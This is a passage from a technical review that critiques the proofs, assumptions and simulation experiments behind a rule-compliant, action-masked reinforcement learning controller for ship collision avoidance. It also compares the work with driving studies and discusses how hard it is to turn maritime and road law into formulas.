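The mirror-image case is more serious. If the slower vessel is 20° to port, on a course 40° to the right, then keep and overtake are both true, so R5 requires the ego vessel to turn by at least 20° while R6 forbids a turn of 10° or more. Krasowski and Althoff miss this case because their proof wrongly tests whether the other vessel is in the sector behind the ego vessel, when the definition of overtake requires the ego vessel to be in the sector behind the other.

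By law the ego vessel is overtaking here and must keep clear. The rulebook leads to the same result, because R5 outranks R6. The statechart probably does too, since its persistence test starts the overtaking rule one step before the encounter begins. But the lemma is false as printed, and the proof of Theorem 1 relies on it. Adding the condition "the ego vessel is not overtaking" to crossing and to the first half of keep would repair the lemma.

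### Does the statechart follow the rulebook?

In symbols, Theorem 1 is

Γ, ρ₀ ⊨ ⟨Φ, ≤⟩

Γ is the statechart, ρ₀ its no-conflict state, Φ the set of rules and ≤ their order of priority. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof goes through the rules:

- At the start no rule applies, by assumption, so the no-conflict state is correct.
- Whenever the emergency test succeeds, the statechart enters the emergency state and stays there until the emergency is resolved. This mirrors R1, which overrides everything else.
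- Once a give-way rule (R3, R4 or R5) applies, the statechart stays in the matching state until the collision course ends or an emergency begins. No other give-way rule can interrupt it, as the rulebook requires.
- The stand-on state lasts while keep is true. If keep becomes false and the ships are still on a collision course, a give-way rule takes over.

The proof also includes the claim that the statechart enters one of the four encounter states whenever a collision course arises without an emergency. Krasowski and Althoff deduce this from Lemma 1 and from the observation that a collision is possible in each encounter state. Neither is enough, because the lemma would give at most one encounter type when the claim needs at least one. The observation shows that an encounter implies a collision course, which is the converse of what is needed.

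Some collision courses meet none of the definitions. For example, the ego vessel might head north at 6 m/s while another vessel is 4,000 m away and 4° to starboard. The other vessel sails at 4 m/s on a collision course 10° from due south. This is not a crossing, because the other vessel is in the front sector, and it is not head-on, because the courses are more than 5° from opposite. It is also not an overtaking, and the ego vessel is not the stand-on vessel, so none of the rules R3 to R6 applies.

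Seen from the other ship, the ego vessel is 6° to port and heading right, so the same formulas would require the other ship to stand on. Both ships may therefore hold their course for roughly two and a half minutes, from about 4,200 m apart until the emergency test succeeds at about 2,650 m. A human officer would treat the situation as head-on, or at least as a reason to turn.

Theorem 1 still holds in this example, but only vacuously. If no rule applies, the rulebook requires nothing, so a statechart that stays in the no-conflict state satisfies it. Proving compliance with the specification cannot fix this gap in the specification itself.

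### From the statechart to the ship's path

The proof of Theorem 2 lists the permitted actions for each state. In the no-conflict state no rule applies, so all 49 ordinary actions comply. In the emergency state only the emergency action is available. In the stand-on state the ship holds its course and speed, and in the give-way states it follows a manoeuvre that the search has verified. The mask removes all other actions, so every step complies with the rule in force, and therefore the whole path satisfies the rulebook.

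The argument for the first of these cases is slightly incomplete. In the running example, the sharper turn ends the collision course after 40 s, and the statechart returns to the no-conflict state. But R3 requires the risk of collision to be absent at some point between 60 and 200 s, so the duty from the old encounter still applies. An agent with a free choice of actions could turn back before 60 s have passed. A new crossing or an emergency would then normally intervene, but the proof should include that step.

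In the give-way case, the proof that R3 is satisfied also needs the other vessel to keep its course and speed, a condition missing from the formal list of assumptions. The search assumes this behaviour and stops as soon as one manoeuvre passes. If the other vessel in the running example turned 20° to port just as the ego vessel began its sharper turn, then after 40 s the ships would be due to pass about 450 m apart, inside the 525 m radius that counts as a collision course. The agent could then choose only continuations of its verified manoeuvre, and there would be none, because the search ended after one segment. The emergency test would succeed and the emergency controller would take over.

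### Five assumptions and how each can fail

Krasowski and Althoff list five assumptions:

1. The encounter takes place on the open sea, without traffic signs, separation zones or static obstacles.
2. There is exactly one other vessel, and both vessels are power-driven.
3. A simple set of equations describes the ego vessel's motion exactly.
4. The program knows the other vessel's current state without measurement error.
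5. No collision rule applies at the start.

Without the first assumption, a verified turn can run the ship aground. The search checks each manoeuvre only against the other vessel's hull, so a shoal 500 m to starboard would not affect the result. In a separation zone, where ships must follow lanes, the same turn could put the ship into oncoming traffic.

The second assumption excludes sailing vessels, for which other rules decide who gives way. If one were present, R3 to R6 could require the ego vessel to stand on when the law requires it to keep clear. The assumption also excludes a third ship, whose path the ego vessel would not take into account when choosing a manoeuvre.

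The equations in the third assumption are

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω, v̇ = a

where x and y give the ship's position, θ its heading and v its speed, and the dots mean rates of change. The controller sets the turning rate ω and the acceleration a directly. A ship that obeys these equations starts to turn at the full rate immediately and always moves exactly where its bow points. Real ships do neither. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, describe their dynamics as nonlinear and uncertain, with disturbances from waves, currents and wind.

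A delay in turning would change the outcome of the running example. If the turning rate built up steadily over 20 s, the sharper turn would reach about 31° in 40 s instead of 41°, and the gentler turn about 21° instead of 27.5°. The gentler turn would only just meet the 20° minimum. The sharper turn would no longer avoid an emergency, since it does so by only a few metres even when the ship turns at the full rate from the start. A uniform current matters less because it carries both ships equally and leaves their relative motion unchanged.

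Errors of this size would cause a rule violation long before a collision, because the collision course test already includes a wide margin. The remedy would be to predict a region for the ego vessel as well, wide enough to cover its delays and drift, and to check manoeuvres against that region, though more manoeuvres would then fail.

The fourth assumption rules out measurement errors. Such errors can change which traffic rule the program applies, as well as the distances it uses. The boundary between the front sector and the side sectors is at 5°. If the other vessel is 5.5° to starboard and the radar places it at 4.5°, the program can fail to detect a crossing, and the statechart may select the head-on rule or no rule. If the sensors miss the vessel, the program permits all 49 actions.

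The fifth assumption is needed because R3 takes effect at the last step before a crossing begins. If someone switches the system on in the middle of a crossing, that step has already passed, so the premise of R3 never becomes true for that encounter and the ship has no formal duty to give way.

Some of Krasowski and Althoff's test encounters seem to break this assumption. A ship that starts 2,000 m from the meeting point and sails at 6 m/s arrives after 333 s. This is within the 420 s horizon, so the collision course already exists at the first step. The program may treat such starts as new encounters, which would be sensible, but the proof does not cover them.

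### When the search finds nothing

Theorem 2 shows that every action in the permitted set complies, but not that the set contains an action. The no-conflict, stand-on and emergency states always permit at least one action, but in a give-way state the set is empty if the search fails for every candidate turn.

Krasowski and Althoff do not treat a failed search as a separate case. They write that if the search tree is empty, the ego vessel is the stand-on vessel and can only hold its course. That is true when the tree is empty because the program never ran a search. But a failed search also returns an empty tree, so a program that implemented the sentence literally would make a give-way vessel hold its course when it should give way. If this lasted for 130 s without an emergency, the vessel would violate R3.

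They do recognise the underlying problem, which they tried to avoid by tuning the parameters by hand.

For ships that approach each other in a straight line, a short calculation shows whether the program detects an encounter before an emergency begins. Let v be the speed at which the distance shrinks. An encounter begins when the ships are 420v metres apart. The emergency test succeeds when their predicted distance in 180 s is no more than the 729 m disc plus about 175 m for the two half-hulls, which happens at a current distance of 180v + 904 metres. The encounter comes first only if

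420v > 180v + 904

which requires v to be more than about 3.8 m/s.

Many overtakings are slower than that. If the ego vessel approaches at 7 m/s from directly behind a ship sailing at 4 m/s, the gap closes at 3 m/s. The emergency test succeeds at about 1,440 m, but the overtaking rule would begin only at 1,260 m, so the emergency controller takes over before the agent can choose an ordinary overtaking turn. This does not violate the rulebook, because R1 has priority, but R5 hardly ever governs a slow overtaking.

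Krasowski and Althoff suggest that theorem provers, programs that construct or check formal proofs, could establish that the chosen parameters always leave the rules satisfiable. They expect this to be hard because positions, speeds and controls vary continuously. However, only five numbers describe the situation at the start of an encounter: the distance, the bearing, the difference between the courses and the two speeds. A program could divide the possible values into small boxes and try to prove for each box that at least one turn passes. Another candidate is constraint programming, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. *Constraint Programming-Based Verification of COLREG Safety* (Vain, Tsiopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the collision regulations and includes dynamic deadlock among its topics.

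### The emergency rule and collisions

The emergency rule is

R1: G(is_emergency ⇒ (emergency_maneuver U is_emergency_resolved))

Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that their controller minimises risk, so emergency_maneuver stands for whatever the controller does. The proofs do not depend on how it steers, and the same argument would prove Theorem 2 even if the controller steered straight at the other ship.

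So the theorems do not exclude collisions. Rules R3 to R6 keep ships apart when both behave as expected, and the emergency controller must handle all other cases. It may do this very well. Krasowski and Althoff saw no collisions involving the safe agent in any of their tests, a result they describe as empirical. But this evidence, like the evidence for an ordinary controller, consists of simulated encounters in which nothing went wrong.

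Under the strict reading of "until", R1 also requires every emergency to end, and no theorem proves that every emergency does. When the ego vessel accelerates away from a ship on a parallel course, the test for a resolved emergency, as printed in the paper, never succeeds, so the ego vessel would violate R1 even though it is sailing away safely.

The sign in the same test's distance condition is reversed, but Theorem 1 holds with either sign because the rule and the statechart use the same predicate, so an error in it affects both equally. This shows how little the proof depends on the content of a rule. Anyone who implements the rule should require the distance given in the text, more than 350 m, and compare the formula with the peer-reviewed version that Krasowski and Althoff published in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* (volume 9, issue 12).

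### Keeping a safe action available

Control engineers call a method recursively feasible if taking a permitted action now guarantees that another permitted action will be available at the next step. The general scheme of Krasowski and colleagues includes this guarantee in its definition of a verified action.

They describe two ways to satisfy this definition. The first is to compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of states that the controller can always keep the system in. The mask then permits only actions that keep it there. The second is to predict the system's motion up to a fixed horizon and require that it end in a safe terminal set, where the system can remain safe indefinitely.

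For example, suppose one car follows another on a straight road and both can brake at 8 m/s². The car behind drives at 25 m/s and needs 39 m to stop, and the car in front drives at 20 m/s and needs 25 m. If the gap is at least the difference, 14 m, the car behind can avoid a collision by braking as hard as the car in front. States with a large enough gap are called invariably safe, meaning that the car can stay out of danger for as long as necessary.

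Now suppose the gap is 20 m and the agent chooses an action every half second. The program must allow for full braking by the car in front. If the agent kept its speed, the gap would shrink to 16.5 m and the speeds would be 25 and 16 m/s, which require a gap of 23 m. The mask therefore forbids this action. If the agent brakes fully, the gap shrinks to 17.5 m, but the speeds are then 21 and 16 m/s, which require only 11.6 m. With equal braking power, full braking never uses up the spare distance, so it remains permitted at every later step and the permitted set can never be empty.

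Full braking is the fail-safe manoeuvre here. On busier roads, a planner can compute and store a new fail-safe manoeuvre at each step. The car takes the first part of its intended path only if a verified fail-safe manoeuvre can follow. If the next search fails, the car carries out the verified manoeuvre it has stored. *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial on making automated vehicles comply with traffic rules, covers fail-safe planning, set-based prediction and trajectory repair.

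The ship's mask has no such look-ahead in the no-conflict state. Suppose two ships sail north side by side at 6 m/s, 1,200 m apart, with the other ship to the agent's starboard. No rule applies, so the agent may choose any action. If it turns to starboard at 0.018 rad/s for two steps, its course changes by about 21° and the distance predicted for 180 s later drops to about 800 m, which counts as an emergency. The mask permits both turns. The penalty for emergency steps discourages them, but a recursively feasible mask would have forbidden the second.

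Applying the method used on roads to ships would not be easy. A stopped car is in a recognised safe state because the law expects the traffic behind it to stop too, but a stopped ship may lie in another ship's path. Sailing away would not guarantee safety either. In the prediction model, the other vessel can reach 10 m/s in any direction, while the ego vessel's top speed is 9.5 m/s, so a pursuing vessel would eventually catch up from any distance. No state on the open sea is therefore invariably safe under this model.

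A proof for ships would need several things that are missing at present:

- A legal definition of when an encounter is over for good. It would have to include an assumption about the other vessel, for example that it does not turn back towards a ship it has already passed.
- A fail-safe manoeuvre that leads to such a state, which the program verifies against the whole region that the other vessel could occupy under that assumption.
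- A mask that permits an action only if a fail-safe manoeuvre exists from every state the action could lead to, including when no rule is in force.
- A proof that at least one give-way turn passes the checks at the start of every encounter that is not an emergency.

The first of these is partly a matter for regulators. Krasowski and Althoff point out that planners for cars, aircraft and robots working near people already use states that stay safe indefinitely, but that the COLREGS describe no such states.

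### What the guarantee leaves out

The rules do not require the ship to reach its destination. An agent that sailed in circles on an empty sea or left the area to avoid traffic would satisfy every formula. Reaching the destination depends entirely on the reward and on training. A rule such as "eventually reach the goal" is easy to write with the operator F, but the program would have to plan the whole voyage to guarantee it, and another vessel could still delay the ship indefinitely.

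The theorems also apply only to the formulas and pseudocode, not to the software that ran in the experiments. The proofs would still hold if degrees and radians, or port and starboard, were mixed up in the code.

Krasowski and Althoff wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, would have rejected the swapped sector test in Lemma 1. Formalising two theorems about a six-state machine in this way would be a modest project. Connecting the result to the running code would take much longer, because the code also involves geometry, reachable sets and rounding errors.

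## What have the experiments shown?

Krasowski and Althoff tested in simulation how often the ship arrives and whether the software follows the rules. They used 2,000 encounters they constructed and 49 from recorded traffic. Krasowski and other colleagues had run similar experiments with cars in 2020 and 2022.

### Two thousand constructed encounters

Krasowski and Althoff generated these encounters at random because dangerous ones are rare in recorded traffic. They used 1,400 for training and kept 600 for testing. In each encounter, the agent has 1,700 s to reach a strip of water 400 m long and 60 m wide, about 4,500 m from the start. The voyage ends early if the ship collides, stops or leaves the permitted area.

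They compared three kinds of agent:

- The baseline agent has no mask, and its reward reflects other traffic only through the penalty for a collision.
- The rule-reward agent has no mask either, but its reward includes the extra penalty for approaching another vessel.
- The masked agent has the same reward as the rule-reward agent, plus the penalty for steps under emergency control.

The researchers trained ten agents of each kind, each from a different random seed, for three million steps of ten seconds, the equivalent of almost a year at sea per agent. By the end, all three kinds reached the destination in about 90% of training voyages. The masked agents never collided, while the unmasked agents collided in about 5% of voyages, or roughly 2,700 times per agent if a voyage takes about 55 steps.

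Each row of the table averages the test results of ten agents on 600 encounters each, or 6,000 voyages in total. In the third and fourth rows, Krasowski and Althoff switched the mask on only after training.

| Agent | Mask | Reached destination | Average voyage | Collided | Violations per voyage | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 566 s | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
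| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 544 s | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | After training | 44.0% | 678 s | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | After training | 47.6% | 702 s | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Masked | During and after training | 86.3% | 647 s | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

The absence of collisions is an experimental finding, because no theorem rules them out. The rule-reward agents collided 171 times in 6,000 voyages, a rate of 2.85%. Ten agents facing the same encounter are not ten independent trials, but the result is clear even if each encounter counts only once. An agent with that collision rate would have less than a one in ten million chance of getting through 600 encounters without a collision.

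The masked agents arrived almost as often as the baseline agents, but 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agents, and their voyages lasted 19% longer. The rule-reward agents are the better comparison because their reward differs from that of the masked agents only in the emergency penalty. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the mask makes the task harder because the agent often has to complete an avoidance manoeuvre before it can steer freely, which also limits what it can explore.

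The rule-reward agents represent only one version of the reward-based approach. Krasowski and Althoff took the settings for the extra penalty unchanged from a 2020 study by Meyer and colleagues and report no results for a heavier penalty. A better-tuned penalty might have prevented more collisions.

### How much do the zero violations show?

The zero violations are weaker evidence than the zero collisions, because Krasowski and Althoff count violations with the same formulas that the mask enforces. If a formula misstates the law, a masked ship can break the law without a violation being counted. The count does check that the software follows the formulas, but if the mask and the count use the same code for a predicate, an error in that code would affect both and go undetected.

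The averages for the unmasked agents are hard to interpret too. A stand-on vessel gets one violation for every time step in which it breaks its duty, while a give-way vessel gets one for a whole encounter without a proper manoeuvre. A stand-on vessel that stays off its course for two minutes gets 12 violations, and a ship that ignores a duty to give way gets 1. An average of 2.24 could come from many voyages with a missed turn or from a few with long stand-on violations. The share of voyages with at least one violation would have been more informative.

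The count also covers only the ordinary rules, R3 to R6, which do not apply during an emergency. Emergencies took up about 40 s of the masked agents' average voyage, and no score measures how well the ship behaved during that time.

These tests also could not show what happens when the assumptions behind the proof fail, because the simulator exactly satisfies the assumptions about motion and measurement. The other vessel starts with a random change of at most 2.9° in course and 0.1 m/s in speed, then stays close to the straight path that the search for give-way manoeuvres predicts.

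The tests include one kind of rule-breaking. When the ego vessel has to stand on, the other vessel should give way but never does. The emergency controller handled this every time. But no vessel turned towards the ego vessel, gave way late or turned to port in a head-on encounter. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that their controller avoids collisions even when other vessels break the rules, but the constructed encounters support this only for vessels that keep going straight.

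### Switching on the mask after training

To save time, a developer could train an agent without a mask and add the mask before deployment. In the constructed encounters, this prevented all collisions but cut the arrival rate by about 43 percentage points for both kinds of agent.

Krasowski and Althoff suspect a distribution shift, meaning that the agent meets different situations in use than in training. An agent trained without the mask learns to sail fairly directly towards its destination. Once the mask is on, a give-way duty can require the ship to turn by 40° or more and hold that course for minutes, and the emergency controller can take it further off its route. The agent then has to find its way back from places it rarely or never visited in training.

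They did not test this explanation, but the voyage times support it. Voyages by the baseline agents with the added mask lasted 678 s on average, and a successful voyage takes at least about 470 s, even at top speed. If the average covers all voyages, at most about 28% of them can have run until the 1,700 s limit. But 56% of the voyages failed, and none ended in a collision, so in at least half of the failures the ship must have stopped or left the permitted area, as one would expect of an agent that had lost its way.

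The emergency penalty may also have contributed, because only the masked agents trained with it. With the mask on, the agents trained without the mask spent about 70 s per voyage under emergency control, compared with about 40 s for the masked agents. An agent that heads straight back towards its destination after an emergency may sail into another one. Training the unmasked agents further with the mask on would show how quickly they could adapt.

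### Forty-nine encounters from recorded traffic

For a more realistic test, Krasowski and Althoff used tracking data that ships had broadcast off the US coast in January 2019. From about 30 GB of raw data, they selected pairs of ships whose paths crossed and that came within 5,000 m of each other. They replaced one ship in each pair with the ego vessel, which started about 2,000 m before the closest encounter and had its destination about 2,000 m beyond it. Each of the ten agents sailed all 49 encounters, so each row of the table covers 490 voyages.

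| Agent | Mask | Reached destination | Average voyage | Collided | Violations per voyage | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 83.1% | 563 s | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
| Rule-reward | None | 84.7% | 550 s | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Baseline | After training | 78.3% | 591 s | 0% | 0 | 2.35% |
| Rule-reward | After training | 82.4% | 565 s | 0% | 0 | 1.84% |
| Masked | During and after training | 78.2% | 630 s | 0% | 0 | 2.98% |

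A collision rate of 0.41% over 490 voyages is two collisions. An agent with that underlying rate would complete 490 voyages without a collision about 13% of the time by chance, so the zeros in this table are only weak evidence that the mask prevents collisions. Nearly all the evidence for that comes from the constructed encounters.

Most of the recorded encounters were probably not very dangerous, since two ships whose paths cross can meet the selection criteria while passing several kilometres apart. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that these encounters were less critical than the constructed ones, and the lower rates of violations and emergencies are consistent with this. The rule-reward agents broke slightly more rules than the baseline agents in the recorded encounters but fewer in the constructed ones, so the extra penalty did not consistently improve compliance.

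Adding the mask after training lowered the arrival rate by 4.8 percentage points for the baseline agents and 2.3 for the rule-reward agents. The agents trained with the mask did not differ significantly in arrival rate from either group that had it added later (p = 0.951 against the baseline agents and 0.248 against the rule-reward agents), although ten agents of each kind are too few to rule out a modest difference. The timing of the mask seems to matter less when the mask seldom interferes. Here the late-masked agents spent about 2% of their steps under emergency control, compared with 10% in the constructed encounters.

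Another weakness of the recorded vessels is that they do not react to the ego vessel. Their paths are realistic, but they only repeat what their crews did in 2019. If a crew turned to avoid the ship that the ego vessel has replaced, the recorded vessel makes the same turn at the same moment, even if the ego vessel is somewhere else. This can make the encounter easier than it should be when the ego vessel stands on. If the ego vessel is already giving way, the turn can take the other vessel off the straight path that the search relied on.

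### Changing lanes on the motorway

In their 2020 motorway study, Krasowski and colleagues reached a different conclusion about when to add the mask. They used 5.1 hours of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, divided into scenarios of about 12.5 s. They removed a car from each scenario and gave the agent that car's start and final positions. They trained agents on 80% of the scenarios and tested them on the rest, using two kinds of network, one with memory of earlier observations and one without.

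Without a mask, agents with memory reached the goal in 95.0% of test scenarios and collided in 1.3%, while agents without memory reached it in 97.1% and collided in 0.8%. Agents trained with the mask caused no collisions, but those with memory reached the goal in only 87.5% of scenarios and those without memory in only 75.4%. These figures exclude scenarios in which another car caused the collision, for example by hitting the agent from behind, because the recorded drivers could not react to the agent.

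When the researchers added the mask to the agents trained without one, those agents reached the goal in 87% of scenarios and caused no collisions, matching the better of the two agents trained with the mask. This is probably because the mask hardly changed their task. The human drivers had changed lanes only about once in ten scenarios, and the fallback was a cruise control that kept the car moving towards its goal, whereas a give-way turn takes a ship away from its destination.

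Removing the mask after training was much worse. The agents with memory then collided in 23% of test scenarios and those without memory in 27%, compared with about 1% for agents that had never had a mask. Like Huang and Ontañón's game-playing agents, the agents trained with a mask had never learned to avoid the actions it had blocked.

The gap between 87.5% and 75.4% may also matter for the masked ship agents, which have no memory to make up for what they cannot observe. On the motorway, memory did not help the unmasked agents, but it seems to have helped the masked ones, perhaps by letting them infer things such as the acceleration of nearby cars. The evidence is slight because the two networks performed almost equally during training.

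Agents with the mask needed one million training steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, about 49 times as long. Training with the mask therefore took 16 times as long overall, mainly because the program had to generate and check a trajectory for every possible action.

The masked agents drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers and never violated the safe distance, which the humans sometimes did. But in dense traffic, the agents were more cautious than the humans.

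### Crossing junctions in the city

This caution hurt performance much more in urban traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022), Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff trained agents on 4,829 scenarios from drone recordings of three junctions in Aachen. The agent could choose among 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration. One set of checks kept it at a safe distance from cars in its own lane and in any lane it wanted to enter. A second set kept it out of any part of the junction that another vehicle might occupy at the same time.

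The researchers also trained agents with only one set of checks. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached its goal and, in brackets, the share in which it caused a collision.

| Checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
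| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the agents with both sets of checks caused no collisions, but they reached the goal in fewer than a third of the scenarios. The lane checks alone made agents reach the goal more often and collide less at two of the three junctions. Krasowski and colleagues infer that an agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. At Heckstraße, the third junction, the lane checks slightly worsened both results. The collision rate rose from 1.4% to 2.4%, but the test set had only about 290 scenarios, so this was an increase from about four collisions to about seven.

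The true performance in city traffic was probably even lower, because the researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction, where the agent mostly stopped and could not reach its goal with the checks switched on. They also left out pedestrians, cyclists, and scenarios that began in an unsafe state or with another car suddenly appearing close to the agent. Some of these exclusions were reasonable, since no controller can be responsible for a situation that is already unsafe when it takes over, but a real car would face all of these conditions.

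In 2022 Krasowski and colleagues blamed the low arrival rates mainly on cautious parameters, although they also expected traffic rules to help. The ship results are encouraging because the ship's ordinary manoeuvres rely on the other vessel obeying maritime traffic rules, and the masked agent still arrives in 86% of voyages. But the ship is also in open water with only one other vessel nearby, which could also help it arrive. Measuring how much the traffic rules contribute would require training the same urban agent at the same junctions with and without right-of-way rules.

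### Real vehicles and independent tests

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff extended the motorway work to continuous controls. Their program replaces an unsafe trajectory with the closest safe one. They first tested it with random actions instead of a trained agent, and the vehicle never caused a collision or left the road at any planning horizon they tried. This is good evidence that the safety of such a system does not depend on what the agent has learned.

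The checks took 473 ms on average, which was still too slow because the car was supposed to plan a new trajectory every 400 ms. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the program's Python interfaces. They tested the learned agent only in simulation, although earlier work had used their mathematical model of the vehicle in real test drives.

Krasowski and Althoff likewise leave tests on a real vessel to future work. A brief search in October 2026 found no such test of their masked agent and no replication by an independent group, though it may have missed some. Müller and colleagues also studied encounters between two vessels on the open sea, but that study is not an independent check because Krasowski and Althoff co-authored it.

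Sea trials are possible. Krasowski and Althoff cite a 2019 experiment in which Kufoalor and colleagues tested a planner on the water with two other vessels. That planner used optimisation instead of a learned policy and had no proof of compliance. *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses how to transfer learned policies from simulation to real vessels in congested waters. According to its review of earlier work, most projects that combine ship control with navigation put the collision rules into the reward.

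Researchers could also make the simulations more demanding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) describes tests with several driving styles and traffic densities, and a virtual-reality simulator with a human driver in the loop. A ship simulator could similarly include vessels that give way late, turn the wrong way or respond to the ego vessel's actions. Krasowski and Althoff have published their 2,000 constructed encounters, so another group could first rerun the original tests and then count the violations with its own rule formulas.

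## Does satisfying the formula mean obeying the law?

Another group counting violations with its own formulas would probably get different totals, because the COLREGS leave so many numbers unspecified. Rule 8 calls for action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and Rule 6 requires a "safe speed". Someone has to replace such a phrase with a test before a mask can enforce it, and a ship may pass that test while breaking the law or fail it while obeying.

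### Numbers in place of judgement

How much time is ample depends on the ship. CommonOcean, a public collection of ship models and traffic scenarios, includes a 175 m ship that can brake at 0.24 m/s² and a 305 m ship that can brake at only 0.0127 m/s². From 6 m/s, the shorter ship needs 25 s to stop and the longer one almost eight minutes. A captain of the longer ship would act much earlier, but under R3, the crossing rule, both ships have the same 130 s to complete a turn.

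Rule 6 lists factors to consider when choosing a safe speed, such as visibility, traffic density and how well the ship handles. The formal rulebook has no test for safe speed, so the simulated ship's top speed of 9.5 m/s always counts as safe. That may be reasonable in clear weather with one other ship nearby, but not if the steering has just developed a fault.

The formulas do not represent good seamanship. Under Rule 2(a), a crew that followed every specific rule can still be at fault for neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamen would take.

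Whether a maneuver satisfies R3 can depend on the minimum turn, which is set at 20°. In the running example, suppose the ego vessel makes the gentler turn, 27.5° to starboard in 40 s, and then holds its new course. It passes the other ship at about 630 m. Leaving the emergency test aside, this path satisfies R3, but it would violate the rule if the minimum were 30°.

Both numbers are defensible. Rule 8 requires a turn that another vessel can readily notice, and 20° is easy to notice in daylight. At night, the other crew relies on the ego vessel's sidelights. They see the green starboard light at first, then the red port light once the ego vessel's bow has swung past them. The colour changes about 170 s after the start of the 27.5° turn, but only about 60 s after the start of the 41° turn. An expert who wants an early and unmistakable signal could reasonably ask for 30° or more.

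The formulas also leave a gap between the course changes they allow. A stand-on vessel must change course by less than 10° and a give-way vessel by at least 20°, so a 15° turn is a violation for either vessel.

Rule 2(b) is even harder to express as a number, because it permits "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". The closest formal rule is the emergency rule, R1. It is too narrow because it responds only to the other vessel, so a shoal or a person overboard does not release the ship from its duty to turn. R1 is also too broad, since it can take effect even after a correct 30° turn away from a law-abiding ship, a situation few captains would call immediate danger.

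### Exceptions that nobody has listed

The deeper legal objection, which better numbers would not remove, is that a formula has to fix the meaning of a law's terms in advance. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they write general terms, which lawyers call open-textured, and leave courts to decide what those terms mean and when a rule gives way.

Dutch road law illustrates the problem, although most of its rules are precise. Drivers must keep right, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and not if a police officer directs them elsewhere. A programmer can write these exceptions into the condition:

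G((on_public_road ∧ ¬traffic_jam ∧ ¬officer_directs_left) ⇒ keep_right)

This works for any exception that someone has anticipated. But Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids causing danger or impeding traffic, and it overrides the detailed rules whenever following them would do either. A complete formula would need a predicate for "dangerous in the circumstances", and evaluating it would require the same judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

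A car can also break such a general rule while satisfying a specific one by a wide margin. Police in California stopped a self-driving Google car that was holding up a line of traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety. The car satisfied "always below 35 mph" with a robustness of 11 mph, but the police relied on another rule that forbids driving so slowly that it blocks normal traffic.

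Sometimes the law is unsettled until a court rules. Dutch legislation did not establish which prevails when the ordinary priority rules conflict with the special duty of drivers who are reversing or changing lanes. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the special duty prevails. Anyone formalising these rules before then would have had to guess which took precedence.

Courts also judge conduct after the event, using facts that no rule mentions. Under Dutch law, the owner of a car that hits a cyclist is usually liable even if the driver broke no traffic rule. The owner can escape liability by proving force majeure, but courts seldom accept this defence. In one case, a court remarked that cycling without lights after dark is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam, which in effect means that drivers must expect it. A formula could include that expectation, but only after someone recognises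 that it matters.

This objection refutes the claim that a formula captures the whole meaning of a law, but it is weaker against using formulas to control a vehicle. A court has to classify every case, including borderline ones, whereas a ship needs only one clearly lawful course of action, so its designers can often avoid borderline cases. For example, a 41° turn satisfies R3 whether the minimum is 20° or 30°.

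That strategy fails when there is a duty on each side of the border. A stand-on vessel breaks its duty to hold course if it acts too early, and its duty to help avoid a collision if it acts too late. The law permits early action if the other vessel is clearly not giving way, but deciding whether that is clear again requires judgement.

### What explicit numbers are good for

Replacing the formulas with a learned or hand-tuned system would still require interpreting the law, and would make the interpretation harder to find. Krasowski and Althoff point out that many ship planners include the COLREGS indirectly, through geometric thresholds, virtual obstacles or cost functions, and that outsiders often cannot tell which reading of the law the programmers chose. When the rule is written as a formula, a maritime lawyer can see the 20° figure and object to it.

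The number is also easy to change, and engineers can trace the effects. If a regulator raised the minimum to 30°, the search could use only the sharper of its two turning rates, because the gentler one changes the course by just 27.5° in one segment. The mask would enforce the new rule immediately, without retraining. The agent might reach its destination less often until it had trained under the stricter mask, but engineers could measure any drop before anyone adopted the rule.

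Inspecting the marine rules has already improved them. The 2024 version closed a loophole in the 2021 crossing rule, and researchers at DNV found a case in which the revised rules still seem to conflict with the duties of an overtaking ship. Both problems would have been much harder to find in the weights of a neural network. But publishing a number does not give it legal authority, and a court can still decide that 20° was too little in a particular case.

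### Comparing the formulas with real crews

Krasowski and Althoff tested recorded maritime traffic for compliance with their 2021 formulas. This shows that the formulas can be applied to real vessel tracks, but it is a weak test of whether they match the law.

A violation may mean that the crew broke the law or that the formula misstates it. Drivers in the motorway recordings sometimes broke the safe-distance rule, and nobody concluded that the rule was wrong. At sea, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because the tracks leave out much of what the crew knew. For example, two captains may have agreed over the radio how to pass each other, or one ship may have been unable to manoeuvre normally.

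A high compliance rate can mislead as well. In the running example, the duty to give way begins when the ships are about 3,560 m apart. A careful crew that turns at 4,000 m never triggers the duty, so it satisfies the formula only vacuously. If the analyst excludes vacuous cases, the remaining sample contains too many crews that waited.

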